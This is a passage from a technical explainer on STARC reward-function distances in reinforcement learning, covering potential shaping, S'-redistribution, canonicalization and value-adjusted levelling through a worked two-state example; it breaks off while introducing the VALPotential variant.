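# Minimal Canonicalization and Value-Adjusted Levelling in STARC Reward Metrics

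## Reward functions that rank policies the same way

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function scores each step the agent might take, and the designer hopes that high scores go with the behaviour they want. Hand-written reward functions work for most games but fail for many tasks that involve people. Engineers therefore often use reward learning, in which an algorithm infers the reward function from human demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The result is an estimate, so someone has to check it against the reward the designer intended.

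STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics are a family of distances between reward functions. Each one first replaces both reward functions with standard representatives, a step called canonicalization, then rescales them and measures how far apart they are. The replacement makes sense only because reward functions that look very different can rank policies the same way. We need to know exactly when this happens before we can define a distance that works.

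### Why compare rewards without training on them

The obvious way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and identify several problems with it. Training often takes a lot of computation, and a good reward can fail the test because the training algorithm failed to optimise it. A bad reward can also pass if its errors don't affect what the agent does in the test environment. Suppose a user ranks three destinations, and the learned reward ranks the favourite correctly but swaps the other two. The agent goes to the favourite during the test, so the reward passes. If the favourite becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent will go to the place the user likes least.

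Learning a policy may also be unacceptable for safety reasons in live settings such as healthcare or driving, as Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They suggest comparing reward functions directly to screen candidates before any training starts.

In *STARC*, the paper that introduced the metrics, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also reject scoring the learned reward on a test set, which would take less computation. A test set can only show that the reward is accurate on the kind of data it contains, and an agent that optimises the reward will move away from that data. The remaining option is to compare the two reward functions directly.

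### The setting, and a small example

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution μ0 over starting states, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. It also has a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, and a reward function R, which gives a number R(s,a,s') for each such transition. A transition is possible if its probability under τ is above zero and impossible otherwise, but R is defined for both kinds.

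A policy π says how the agent behaves: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. Rewards further off count for less, so a reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t. The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted total reward of an agent that starts in s and follows π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that total into the next reward and everything after it:

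V^π(s) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S')],

where π supplies the action a and τ the next state S'. Averaging V^π over the starting states gives a single number for the whole policy, J(π). The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by J. The theory below assumes finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the agent can reach every state.

The running example has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and move. Stay always keeps the agent in its current state, and move always takes it to the other one. The discount is γ = 0.5, and the agent starts in either state with probability one half. Reward A gives 1 for staying in state 2, reward B gives 1 for staying in state 1, and all other entries are 0. Each reward function has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries, and four of them belong to impossible transitions, such as choosing to stay in state 1 and ending up in state 2.

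Under reward A, the best policy moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. Starting from state 2, it earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Starting from state 1, it earns nothing on the first step and then the same rewards one step later, worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The average over the two starting states is 1.5. A policy that never stays in state 2 earns 0, so J ranges from 0 to 1.5. By symmetry, J has the same range under B. The results for the four deterministic policies are as follows.

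| Policy | J under A | J under B |
|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in state 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stay in both | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in state 1, move in state 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Move in both | 0 | 0 |

A and B have different best policies, but they are not exact opposites. Under both of them, staying everywhere beats moving everywhere.

### What goes wrong with Euclidean distance

A reward function with eight entries can be treated as a vector, but the Euclidean (L2) distance between two such vectors does not show whether they rank policies the same way. A and B are √2, or about 1.41, apart. A and 100A are 99 apart, seventy times as far, yet they rank policies identically because multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies every J by 100. The rewards 0.01A and −0.01A are only 0.02 apart, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

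Skalse and colleagues state more generally that R and cR have the same policy ordering for any positive c, even when they are far apart, and that εR and −εR have opposite orderings, even when they are close together. They exempt constant rewards from the second claim. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the exemption to every trivial reward, meaning one under which all policies have the same J. The wider exemption is correct because some trivial rewards are far from constant, as the next change will show.

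Dividing reward functions by their lengths before comparing them removes differences in scale. Two other changes to a reward function also preserve its ordering of policies, but division does not remove the differences they create.

### Potential shaping

The older of the two comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the potential, and add its discounted change to every reward:

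R2(s,a,s') = R1(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Practitioners use potential shaping to speed up training, since a well-chosen Φ gives the agent hints along the way. It does no harm because the added terms cancel. Along a path s0, s1, s2, … the first step adds γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0), and the second adds γ²Φ(s2) − γΦ(s1), which removes the γΦ(s1) again. After n steps only γ^nΦ(s_n) − Φ(s0) remains. The first term shrinks to zero as n grows, so every path that starts in s0 ends up with exactly Φ(s0) less than before. It follows that

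V2^π(s) = V1^π(s) − Φ(s) and J2(π) = J1(π) − E[Φ(S0)],

where S0 is the random starting state. The policy does not appear in the last term. Every policy loses the same amount, and the ranking stands.

In the running example, shaping reward A with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2 produces a reward that gives 1 for moving to state 2, 0 for staying there, and −2 for leaving. The shaped reward appears to describe a different task, because it rewards arriving in state 2, while A rewards staying there. Yet all four values of J fall by exactly 1, from 1.5, 1, 0, 0 to 0.5, 0, −1, −1 in the table's order, so the policies are ranked the same way. The Euclidean distance between A and its shaped version, over all eight entries, is √12, or about 3.46. A is much closer by this measure to B, which has a different best policy, than to its own shaped version.

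Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state. A reward that consists only of a shaping term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), gives every policy the same J. The narrower exemption did not cover trivial rewards of this non-constant kind.

The argument requires the policies to share a starting distribution. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a 2025 paper on judging how well a reward matches a person's preferences, proves that shaping preserves preferences over distributions of paths if and only if those distributions have the same start. In the example, under A, starting in state 2 and staying is worth 2, while starting in state 1 and moving across to stay is worth 1. After the shaping above, the two are worth 0 and 1, so their order reverses. This doesn't affect the policy ordering, which never compares agents that start in different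 places.

### S'-redistribution

The second change is due to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state s and action a, they have the same expected value over next states:

E[R1(s,a,S')] = E[R2(s,a,S')], with S' drawn from τ(s,a).

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 for reaching the first state and 0 for the second, and another gives 0 and 4. The expected reward is 2 in both cases. The agent chooses the action before the next state is drawn, so no policy can exploit the difference. The Bellman equation depends on R only through its average over next states, so redistributing reward among next states without changing that average leaves V and J the same for every policy. Shaping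 changes J by a constant.

Impossible transitions are the extreme case because they have probability zero and don't affect the average, so redistribution can set their rewards to anything. In the running example, every action has only one possible result, so redistribution can change only the four impossible entries. Suppose reward A assigns a million to staying in state 1 and landing in state 2. Its Euclidean distance from the original is now a million, even though no policy can ever receive that reward.

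One could avoid the issue by averaging over next states from the start and working with a reward R(s,a). Skalse and Abate keep s' in their 2024 paper because the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only for one transition function τ, and some of their results cover several. Potential shaping depends only on γ and is harmless under any transition function, whereas S'-redistribution is harmless only under the τ that defines it. If the environment changes and the impossible step becomes possible, an agent can collect the reward of a million. Two earlier reward distances, EPIC (2020) and DARD (2022), standardise only potential shaping, while STARC metrics standardise both potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

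### The policy-ordering theorem

The third change is positive scaling, R2 = cR1 with c > 0, which multiplies J by c. Applying all three changes in any order gives J2 = aJ1 + b, where a > 0 and neither a nor b depends on the policy, so R1 and R2 rank policies the same way.

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a given transition function and discount factor, two reward functions rank policies the same way if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling.

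The new half of the theorem is the "only if". Its proof uses the occupancy measure of a policy, a vector that records the discounted expected number of times the policy makes each transition. J(π) is the dot product of this vector and R, so J is linear in the occupancy measure. The occupancy measures form a full-dimensional region of the affine space they lie in. Two linear functions that rank every point of such a region the same way can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so J1 = aJ2 + b. Scaling R2 by a multiplies J2 by the factor, and shaping with a potential of −b on the starting states adds the constant. The two rewards then have the same J, and it remains to show that they can differ only by shaping and redistribution.

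The last step is to count dimensions. In the running example, the space of rewards has 8 dimensions. The occupancy measures span 3 of them, so the rewards that share a given J form a set of 8 − 3 = 5 dimensions. S'-redistribution accounts for 4, one for each impossible entry. Potential shaping accounts for 1 more, because Φ has two values and must average zero over the starting states to keep J unchanged. The two kinds of change have only the zero reward in common, so their dimensions add up to 5, and no other kind of change is needed. The general proof counts dimensions in the same way for any number of states and actions.

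The theorem is consistent with the older result. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potential shaping is necessary as well as sufficient, so any other change apart from positive linear rescaling may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. Knowing τ is such an assumption, and it makes S'-redistribution safe.

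The 1999 paper is about optimal policies, while the 2023 theorem is about the whole ranking of policies, which is a stricter standard. A reward that gives 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and 1 for staying in state 2 has the same best policy as A. But it gives J = 1 to the policy that always moves and J = 0 to the policy that stays in state 1 and moves out of state 2, whereas A gives those two policies the same J. The difference matters whenever training stops short of the optimum, because the agent then ends up with a lower-ranked policy.

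Skalse and Abate note that if two reward functions rank policies the same way under one starting distribution μ0, they also agree with each other under every other μ0. The ranking they share may change with μ0.

The theorem determines only whether two reward functions rank policies the same way. A and B fall into different classes, as the table showed. So do A and a copy of A that gives an extra 0.001 reward for staying in state 1, because the extra reward breaks the tie at the bottom of A's ranking. We need a distance to distinguish this tiny disagreement from the large one between A and B.

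## How a STARC distance is computed and what canonicalization must satisfy

The three steps of a STARC metric can be written as formulas, where c(R) is the standard representative of a reward function R:

1. Canonicalize: R becomes c(R).
2. Normalize: s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)), or s(R) = c(R) when n(c(R)) = 0.
3. Measure: d(R1,R2) = m(s(R1), s(R2)).

Here c is a canonicalization function, n is a norm (a measure of a vector's length) and m is a metric (a measure of the distance between two vectors). Skalse and colleagues call a distance of this form a STARC metric if c, n and m meet certain conditions.

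### The steps in the running example

In the two-state example, write r11 for the reward for staying in state 1, r12 for moving from 1 to 2, r22 for staying in state 2, and r21 for moving back. One simple way to canonicalize is to shape the reward until staying pays nothing in either state, and then use S'-redistribution to set the four impossible entries to 0. Shaping changes the reward for staying in state 1 by ½Φ(1) − Φ(1) = −½Φ(1), so the potential has to be Φ(1) = 2·r11. In the same way, Φ(2) = 2·r22. Only the rewards for moving are left:

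x = r12 − 2·r11 + r22 for moving out of state 1,

y = r21 − 2·r22 + r11 for moving out of state 2.

An agent that leaves state 1 once and then stays put forever earns x more than an agent that stays in state 1 forever, and y is the same difference for state 2. Under reward A, staying in state 2 forever is worth 2, and an agent that starts in state 1 gets there one step late, so x = 1 and y = −2. Under reward B, x = −2 and y = 1. Apart from the impossible entries, this map is value-adjusted levelling (VAL) for the policy that always stays.

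With the L2 norm for both n and m, the vectors (1, −2) and (−2, 1) each have length √5. Dividing each by its length leaves them √(18/5), or about 1.90, apart, where the maximum for two vectors of length 1 is 2. The table compares the STARC distance with the plain Euclidean distance for the pairs that caused problems earlier.

| Pair of rewards | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
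| A and B | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| A and 100A | 99 | 0 |
| A and its shaped version | 3.46 | 0 |
| A and A with a million on an impossible transition | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.01A and −0.01A | 0.02 | 2 |
| A and A plus 0.001 for staying in state 1 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |

The STARC distance between A and B is about three thousand times the distance in the last row. The policy-ordering theorem could not show this difference in degree.

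The normalizing step treats trivial rewards, under which all policies have the same J, as an exception. Their representative is the zero reward, which can't be divided by its norm because that norm is zero, so s leaves it at zero. Two trivial rewards are therefore at distance 0 from each other. If the L2 norm is used both to normalize and to measure distance, a trivial reward is at distance 1 from every nontrivial reward.

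### Which norms and metrics are allowed

The norm n can be any of the familiar ones, such as L1, L2 or L∞. It only has to be a norm on the image of c, Im(c), which is the set of all rewards that c can produce. So n can also be the range of J over all policies, max J − min J, which is closer to what the designer cares about.

The range of J isn't a norm on the space of all reward functions. A norm may be zero only for the zero vector, but a reward that gives a million on an impossible transition and nothing elsewhere also has a range of 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that within Im(c), only the zero reward has a range of 0. Suppose a reward R in Im(c) has a range of 0. Then all policies have the same value under R, as they do under the zero reward, so the policy-ordering theorem implies that R differs from the zero reward only by shaping, redistribution and scaling. Scaling the zero reward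 does nothing, so R differs from it only by shaping and redistribution. Since c maps all rewards that differ only in those two ways to the same output, and maps the zero reward to zero, R must be zero.

The other properties of a norm are easier to check. Multiplying a reward by a constant k multiplies the range by |k|, because J scales by k and a negative sign only swaps the best and worst policies. For the sum of two rewards R1 and R2, J is the sum of J1 and J2. The maximum of J is at most the sum of the maxima of J1 and J2, and its minimum is at least the sum of their minima, so the range of the sum is at most the sum of the ranges.

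Dividing by the range of J gives every non-trivial reward a gap of exactly 1 between its best and worst policies. In the example, both ranges are 1.5, so s(A) becomes (2/3, −4/3) and s(B) becomes (−4/3, 2/3). Their L2 distance is 2.83 instead of 1.90, although A and B have not changed. A STARC distance is therefore meaningful only alongside the c, n and m that produced it, so Skalse and Abate fix one standard member of the family, with the L2 norm for n and half the L2 distance for m, so that all distances fall between 0 and 1.

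The metric m has to be admissible, which means that it stays within constant factors of some norm p. There must be positive constants ℓ and u such that, for all x and y,

ℓ·p(x − y) ≤ m(x,y) ≤ u·p(x − y).

In a finite-dimensional space, all norms are within constant factors of each other, so a metric that passes this test for one norm passes it for all. Any norm gives an admissible metric. The metric that assigns 0 to equal vectors and 1 to all others fails. It puts A as far from its copy with the extra 0.001 as from B, and that distance stays at 1 as the extra reward shrinks, so no constant u is large enough.

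The angle between two vectors is also admissible, although it doesn't come from a norm. Doubling both vectors doubles any norm-based distance between them but leaves the angle unchanged. The angle is not a metric on the space of all rewards, because A and 2A are different vectors at an angle of 0. But m only has to be a metric on the image of s, where no two non-zero vectors point in the same direction. If n is the L2 norm, all the non-zero vectors there have length 1, and the angle in radians is between 1 and π/2 times the straight-line distance. The angle between A and B is about 2.50 radians, or 143 degrees, and the straight-line distance is 1.90. The angle between the zero vector and any other vector is undefined, so Skalse and colleagues set that distance to π/2.

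### The conditions on c

From here on, the class of a reward R means all the rewards that differ from R by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Scaling is left to n. A canonicalization function is a map c from reward functions to reward functions such that

- c is linear: c(aR1 + bR2) = a·c(R1) + b·c(R2);
- c(R) is in the same class as R;
- c(R1) = c(R2) if and only if R1 and R2 are in the same class.

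Linearity allows n to remove scale. If we add 1 to the output of the running example's map on every possible transition, the output stays in the right class, because adding a constant is a form of potential shaping, and each class still has one output. But the map is no longer linear. The new map sends reward A to 1 for staying in either state, 2 for moving out of state 1 and −1 for moving out of state 2. It sends 100A to 1, 1, 101 and −199 on the same four transitions. These vectors point in different directions, so they are 0.80 apart after normalizing, even though A and 100A rank all policies the same way.

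Handling scale would require only that c(kR) = k·c(R) for positive k. Linearity also makes Im(c) a vector space, so n can be a norm on it.

Because c(R) must stay in R's class, R and c(R) rank policies the same way and have the same range of J. A map would break this condition if it computed x and y as before but wrote them into two of the impossible entries. It would still be linear and give each class its own output, but no policy could collect the rewards it produced. Every output would therefore be trivial, and the range of J would always be 0, which would make it impossible to normalize by that range. With the L2 norm for n and m, however, this map would give exactly the distances in the table, since it only moves the two numbers to different entries. The condition is therefore less important for the distance itself than for using c(R) as a reward function, as the proofs about regret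 do when they replace J by the J of c(R).

The last condition requires rewards in the same class to have the same output. Otherwise, the distance would pick up differences that don't affect the ranking. The identity map fails this requirement, although it is linear and keeps every reward in its class. Under that map, A is still √2 from its shaped version after normalization, the same as its distance from B. The last condition also requires rewards from different classes to have different outputs. This already follows from the condition that c(R) stays in R's class, because a shared output would belong to both classes, and different classes have no members in common. A map that sent every reward to zero would violate both conditions and put A and B at distance 0.

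Under these conditions, d(R1,R2) = 0 exactly when R1 and R2 rank policies the same way. If s(R1) = s(R2) and neither is zero, then c(R1) = k·c(R2) for some positive k. By linearity this equals c(kR2), so R1 and kR2 are in the same class, and the policy-ordering theorem implies that R1 and R2 rank policies the same way. If s(R1) and s(R2) are both zero, both rewards are trivial and all policies tie. Conversely, rewards that rank policies the same way differ only by changes that c and n remove. STARC metrics are strictly speaking pseudometrics, because different rewards can be at distance 0. They inherit symmetry and the triangle inequality from m.

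### Canonicalization as a projection

The conditions on c can be stated compactly using linear algebra. Let N be the set of trivial rewards, which is the class of the zero reward. Sums and multiples of trivial rewards are trivial, so N is a linear subspace. Two rewards are in the same class exactly when their difference is in N, so every other class is a parallel copy of N.

A canonicalization function c sends a reward to zero exactly when the reward is in N, so N is its null space. R and c(R) are in the same class, so c maps them to the same output. Applying c twice is therefore the same as applying it once, and since c is linear, it is a projection. Conversely, any linear projection whose null space is N is a canonicalization function. Canonicalization functions differ only in Im(c), which must contain exactly one reward from each class. If Im(c) is perpendicular to N, then c(R) has the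 smallest L2 norm in its class, so c is a minimal canonicalization.

Skalse and Abate count the dimensions of N by splitting it into two parts. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. The rewards of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) make up a space of |S| dimensions, one for each value of the potential. The rewards whose expected value over next states is zero for every state and action make up a space of |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions, since there are |S||A||S| entries and |S||A| equations. The two spaces share only the zero reward. Any reward that averages to zero over next states gives every policy a value of 0 in every state, whereas a shaping term gives every policy the value −Φ(s) in state s, so a reward of both kinds must have Φ = 0. The dimensions of N therefore add up to |S| + |S||A|(|S| − 1), and the image has

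|S||A||S| − |S| − |S||A|(|S| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 1)

dimensions.

In the running example, N has 2 + 4 = 6 of the 8 dimensions, which leaves 2 for the image, x and y. (The count was 5 in the proof of the policy-ordering theorem because J was fixed there. Here J may shift by a constant, which adds one dimension.) Normalizing by the L2 norm then puts every non-trivial reward on a circle in the x-y plane and every trivial reward at its centre.

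The formula |S|(|A| − 1) also gives the number of free probabilities in a policy, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves all but one of them free. In the example, a policy is fixed by its probabilities of staying in state 1 and in state 2. The reduction is much larger in bigger environments. With 32 states and 4 actions, the size that Skalse and colleagues use in their experiments, a reward function has 4,096 entries, but only 96 dimensions affect how it ranks policies.

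They compare the procedure to a simpler case, in which a person chooses once from a finite list of options. Two utility functions give the same preferences over all lotteries on the list exactly when they differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. One can therefore set the utility of some fixed option to 0, much as c set the reward for staying to 0, and then rescale the whole function to length 1.

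### Removing potential shaping alone

EPIC uses a narrower kind of canonicalization. An EPIC-like canonicalization is linear, its output differs from the original reward R only by potential shaping, and two rewards have the same output if and only if they differ only by potential shaping. An EPIC-like metric then normalizes the outputs and measures the distance between them as a STARC metric does. EPIC's map meets this definition, but DARD's does not, because its output can differ from R by more than potential shaping.

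The null space of an EPIC-like map has only |S| dimensions. In the running example, the image keeps 6 dimensions instead of 2, and the extra 4 hold the impossible entries. Suppose we shape each reward so that staying has reward 0, as before, but leave the impossible entries at whatever values the shaping gives them. With the L2 norm for n and m, the distance between A and a copy of A that assigns a million to staying in state 1 and landing in state 2 is about 1.18, while the STARC distance is 0. In the environment with 32 states and 4 actions, an EPIC-like map removes 32 dimensions and a canonicalization function removes 4,000.

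In exchange, an EPIC-like map doesn't depend on the transition function τ, whereas N does. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with two reward functions on a grid. When the grid is slippery, so that the action "right" leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, both rewards give an average of 1 for going right and −1 for going left. When every step goes where the agent intends, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. Their STARC distance is 0 on the slippery grid and as large as possible on the other. An EPIC-like metric with a fixed n and m must give the same distance on both grids. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the τ of the environment in which the learned reward will be evaluated.

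The difference between the two kinds of map disappears when the environment is deterministic and only possible transitions count. S'-redistribution can then change only the entries for impossible transitions, as in the running example, and these entries are ignored. A reward function is reduced to |S||A| numbers, and shaping accounts for |S| of these dimensions, so both kinds of map leave |S|(|A| − 1). In the running example, shaping removes 2 of the 4 dimensions.

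Both requirements are necessary. Even in a deterministic environment, ignoring impossible transitions when measuring the distance is not enough, because the map may use their rewards to compute its output for possible transitions. EPIC's map does this because it averages over all pairs of states. In a random environment, redistribution can still shift reward between the possible results of an action. For each state and action, an EPIC-like map then keeps one surplus dimension for every possible next state beyond the first.

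## Value-adjusted levelling

Value-adjusted levelling (VAL) removes this surplus by averaging each reward over the next states that an action can lead to. It needs a policy π, which can be any policy, as long as it is the same one for every reward function. For a given reward function R, let V be the value function of π under R. Then

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')], with S' drawn from τ(s,a).

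The next state s' appears on the left but not on the right, so the output is the same for every next state, even one that the action can't reach.

The expression inside the formula's brackets applies potential shaping to the reward, with V as the potential. The expectation then levels the shaped reward by averaging it over next states.

In the running example, let π be the uniform policy, which stays or moves with probability one half each. Under reward A, which gives 1 for staying in state 2, the Bellman equations are

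V(1) = ½ · ½V(1) + ½ · ½V(2),

V(2) = ½ · (1 + ½V(2)) + ½ · ½V(1).

The first equation gives V(2) = 3V(1), and the second then gives V(1) = 1/4 and V(2) = 3/4. VAL adds up three numbers for each action:

| Action | Reward | −V(s) | +½V(S') | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| Move out of state 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Stay in state 2 | 1 | −3/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
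| Move out of state 2 | 0 | −3/4 | 1/8 | −5/8 |

Each result also fills the entry for the impossible transition under the same action. For example, choosing to stay in state 1 but landing in state 2 gets −1/8, the same value as staying there.

The shaped copy of A from earlier, with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2, gives 0 for staying in either state, 1 for moving to state 2 and −2 for moving back. Shaping lowers V by Φ, so V becomes (1/4, −5/4). VAL gives the same four values as before. For state 1, they are 0 − 1/4 + 1/8 = −1/8 for staying and 1 − 1/4 − 5/8 = 1/8 for leaving. For state 2, they are 0 + 5/4 − 5/8 = 5/8 for staying and −2 + 5/4 + 1/8 = −5/8 for leaving.

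The averaging has to come last. If we averaged R first and then shaped it with V, the term γV(s') would make the reward depend on the next state again. A and its shaped copy would then get different outputs. For example, on the impossible transition from state 1 to state 2 under the action "stay", A would get 1/8 and the copy would get −7/8.

### The output is the advantage function

The numbers in the last column have a standard meaning in reinforcement learning. Let Q(s,a) be the expected discounted total reward of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

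Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV(S')].

V(s) doesn't depend on S', so it can come out of the expectation in the VAL formula, which leaves

c(R)(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − V(s).

This is the advantage function of π. It measures how much better it is to take action a now than to let π choose. Under reward A, an agent in state 2 that stays once and then acts at random earns 5/8 more than an agent that acts at random from the start.

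The average of Q(s,a) over actions drawn from π is V(s), because choosing the next action with π and then following π is the same as following π from the start. The advantage therefore averages to zero under π in every state. The uniform policy chooses both actions with equal probability, so the two advantages in each state are negatives of each other, as in the table.

Under c(R), each policy's expected return is its return under R minus J(π), so π itself has a return of 0, whatever R is. The shaping subtracts the average of V over the starting states, which is J(π), and the averaging doesn't change J. Under A, the uniform policy has J = (1/4 + 3/4)/2 = 1/2. The four deterministic policies, which had J = 1.5, 1, 0 and 0 under A, therefore have J = 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 under c(A).

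The identity also shows which rewards VAL can produce. Any reward that does not depend on the next state and averages to zero under π in every state gives V = 0, so VAL leaves it unchanged. These rewards have |S||A| entries and satisfy |S| equations, so they form a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which is the dimension that the image of a canonicalization function must have. With the uniform policy in the running example, every output has the form (−p, p, q, −q), in the order of the table. The output for reward A has p = 1/8 and q = 5/8, and the output for reward B has p = −5/8 and q = −1/8.

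### Why VAL meets the three conditions

A canonicalization function has to be linear, keep each reward in its class, and give two rewards the same output exactly when they are in the same class.

VAL is linear because V is linear in R when the policy is fixed. Skalse and colleagues show this with a vector v_s for each state s, which lists the discounted expected number of times that π makes each transition starting from s. V(s) is the dot product of v_s and R. Reward A assigns 1 to a single transition, so its V is the discounted expected number of times π makes that transition, which is 1/4 from state 1 and 3/4 from state 2. Reward B has V = (3/4, 1/4), and A + B has V = (1, 1), the sum of the two. The rest of the formula consists only of sums and averages, which preserve linearity.

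The proof would fail if each reward were levelled with its own best policy, because the map would not be linear. The best policy has values (1, 2) under A and (2, 1) under B, but under A + B the best policy is to stay everywhere, which has values (2, 2) rather than the sum, (3, 3). In the table's order, the best policy's advantages are (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2) under A and (0, 0, −1, 0) under −A. These vectors are at right angles, so they are 1.41 apart after L2 normalization. A and −A rank all policies in opposite orders, and a linear map would place them at the maximum distance of 2.

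c(R) stays in R's class because it differs from R only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The first operation adds γV(s') − V(s), which is potential shaping for any V. The second replaces the shaped reward with its average over next states. This is S'-redistribution because it leaves that average unchanged.

It remains to show that rewards in the same class have the same output. Suppose first that R2 is R1 shaped with a potential Φ. Then V2(s) = V1(s) − Φ(s), so

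c(R2)(s,a,s') = E[R1(s,a,S') + γΦ(S') − Φ(s) − (V1(s) − Φ(s)) + γ(V1(S') − Φ(S'))].

The Φ terms cancel, leaving c(R1)(s,a,s'). Shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same.

Now suppose R1 and R2 differ by S'-redistribution. They have the same averages over next states and therefore the same V. The VAL formula depends on the reward only through these averages and V, so c(R1) = c(R2).

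If two rewards differ by both kinds of change, we can apply the changes one at a time, and neither alters the output. The converse follows, as before, because c(R) stays in R's class.

Skalse and colleagues write out the calculation for shaping but not for redistribution, and Skalse and Abate do the same when they restate the result. The calculation for redistribution is short, but unlike the one for shaping, it assumes that V and the average over next states use the same transition function.

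### Choosing the policy

Every policy gives a valid canonicalization function, but different policies give different representatives. The table shows three choices in the running example. Both the normalization and the distance measurement use the L2 norm.

| Policy | V under A | VAL of A (stay 1, move 1, stay 2, move 2) | Distance from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | (0, 2) | 0, 1, 0, −2 | 1.90 |
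| Uniform | (1/4, 3/4) | −1/8, 1/8, 5/8, −5/8 | 1.66 |
| Always move | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1.41 |

All three representatives are in A's class. Any two differ by a shaping term, averaged over next states, whose potential is the difference between the two value functions. For example, shaping the uniform policy's representative with Φ = (−1/4, 5/4) and averaging over next states again gives the always-stay representative, with rewards of −1/8 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 0 for staying in state 1 and 1/8 + 1/4 + 5/8 = 1 for leaving it.

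Changing the policy from always staying to always moving reduces the distance between A and B by about a quarter. The policy does not affect which rewards are at distance 0, because all three maps remove the same differences.

We also have to use the same policy for both rewards in a comparison. If we used the always-stay policy for A and the uniform policy for its shaped copy, their normalized representatives would be 0.80 apart, even though A and the copy rank all policies the same way.

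Skalse and colleagues use the uniform policy in their experiments because its value function is easy to estimate and, unlike a deterministic policy, it has exploration built in. In large environments, V must be estimated from sampled transitions, and Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take about as much work as the policy learning it is meant to replace. In the running example, no policy makes VAL the minimal canonicalization for the L2 norm, because VAL copies its values into the impossible entries, where the smallest representative has zeros.

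### Computing V in a different environment

After their proof, Skalse and colleagues remark that the result holds "regardless of which environment" we use to calculate V. They suggest that one could design an environment and a policy specifically to make V easy to calculate. This would be useful if it worked, because V is the part of the formula that takes the most computation.

Suppose we use the real transition function τ to average over next states but compute V with a different one. The map is still linear, and its output is still in R's class, because any function of states can serve as a potential. The shaping calculation also holds, since shaping lowers V by Φ under every transition function. Every step written out in the published proof therefore remains valid.

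The redistribution step does not work when a substitute replaces the transition function τ. Two rewards with the same average rewards over next states under τ can have different averages under the substitute, and then their value functions differ too.

The running example is enough to show this. Compare the zero reward with a reward that gives 1 for choosing to stay in state 1 and landing in state 2, and nothing otherwise. That transition is impossible, so the two rewards are in the same class and should both have the zero reward as their representative. Now compute V in an environment where staying in state 1 leads to state 2 and everything else is unchanged. For the zero reward, V is still zero. For the other reward, the uniform policy's values satisfy

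V(1) = ½ · (1 + ½V(2)) + ½ · ½V(2),

V(2) = ½ · ½V(2) + ½ · ½V(1),

so V = (0.6, 0.2). The real environment never pays the reward of 1, so its averages are all zero and only the terms in V remain. The output is −0.3 for staying in state 1, −0.5 for moving out of it, −0.1 for staying in state 2 and 0.1 for moving out of it.

With the L2 norm for n and m, the two rewards are now at distance 1, although all policies tie under both. We can no longer normalize the second reward by the range of J, because its output is nonzero but has a range of 0. Large rewards on the impossible transition distort the distance more. If we add a million there to A, the result is 1.49 away from A. If we add a million there to both A and −A, the two results are only about 0.000003 apart, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

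We could try to repair the method by averaging R over the real next states before computing V in the substitute environment. Redistribution then no longer affects the output, but shaping does. For example, the reward consisting only of the shaping term for Φ = (0, 2) is trivial, so its representative should also be the zero reward. Its value function would have to be −Φ = (0, −2) for the terms to cancel, but this method gives (−0.6, −2.2), so the output for staying in state 1 is 0.3 instead of 0.

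For the original suggestion to work, the substitute has to agree with τ on every action that the policy might take. If it differs on one of them, some reward on that action averages to zero under τ but not under the substitute, and the same failure follows. If it agrees on all of them, V is the same as in the real environment, so the substitute doesn't make V easier to compute. The policy can be chosen freely, as the remark says, and so can the starting distribution, because V already has a separate value for each starting state. But V must use the same discount γ as the shaping, since otherwise the terms in Φ don't cancel.

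Skalse and Abate repeat the formula and its proof without this remark. The error does not affect the VAL formula as long as V comes from the environment in which we compare the rewards.

### VALPotential, the version without averaging

Skalse and colleagues also define a variant called VALPotential, which they use for comparison in their experiments. It shapes the reward with V but leaves out the average:

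R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s').

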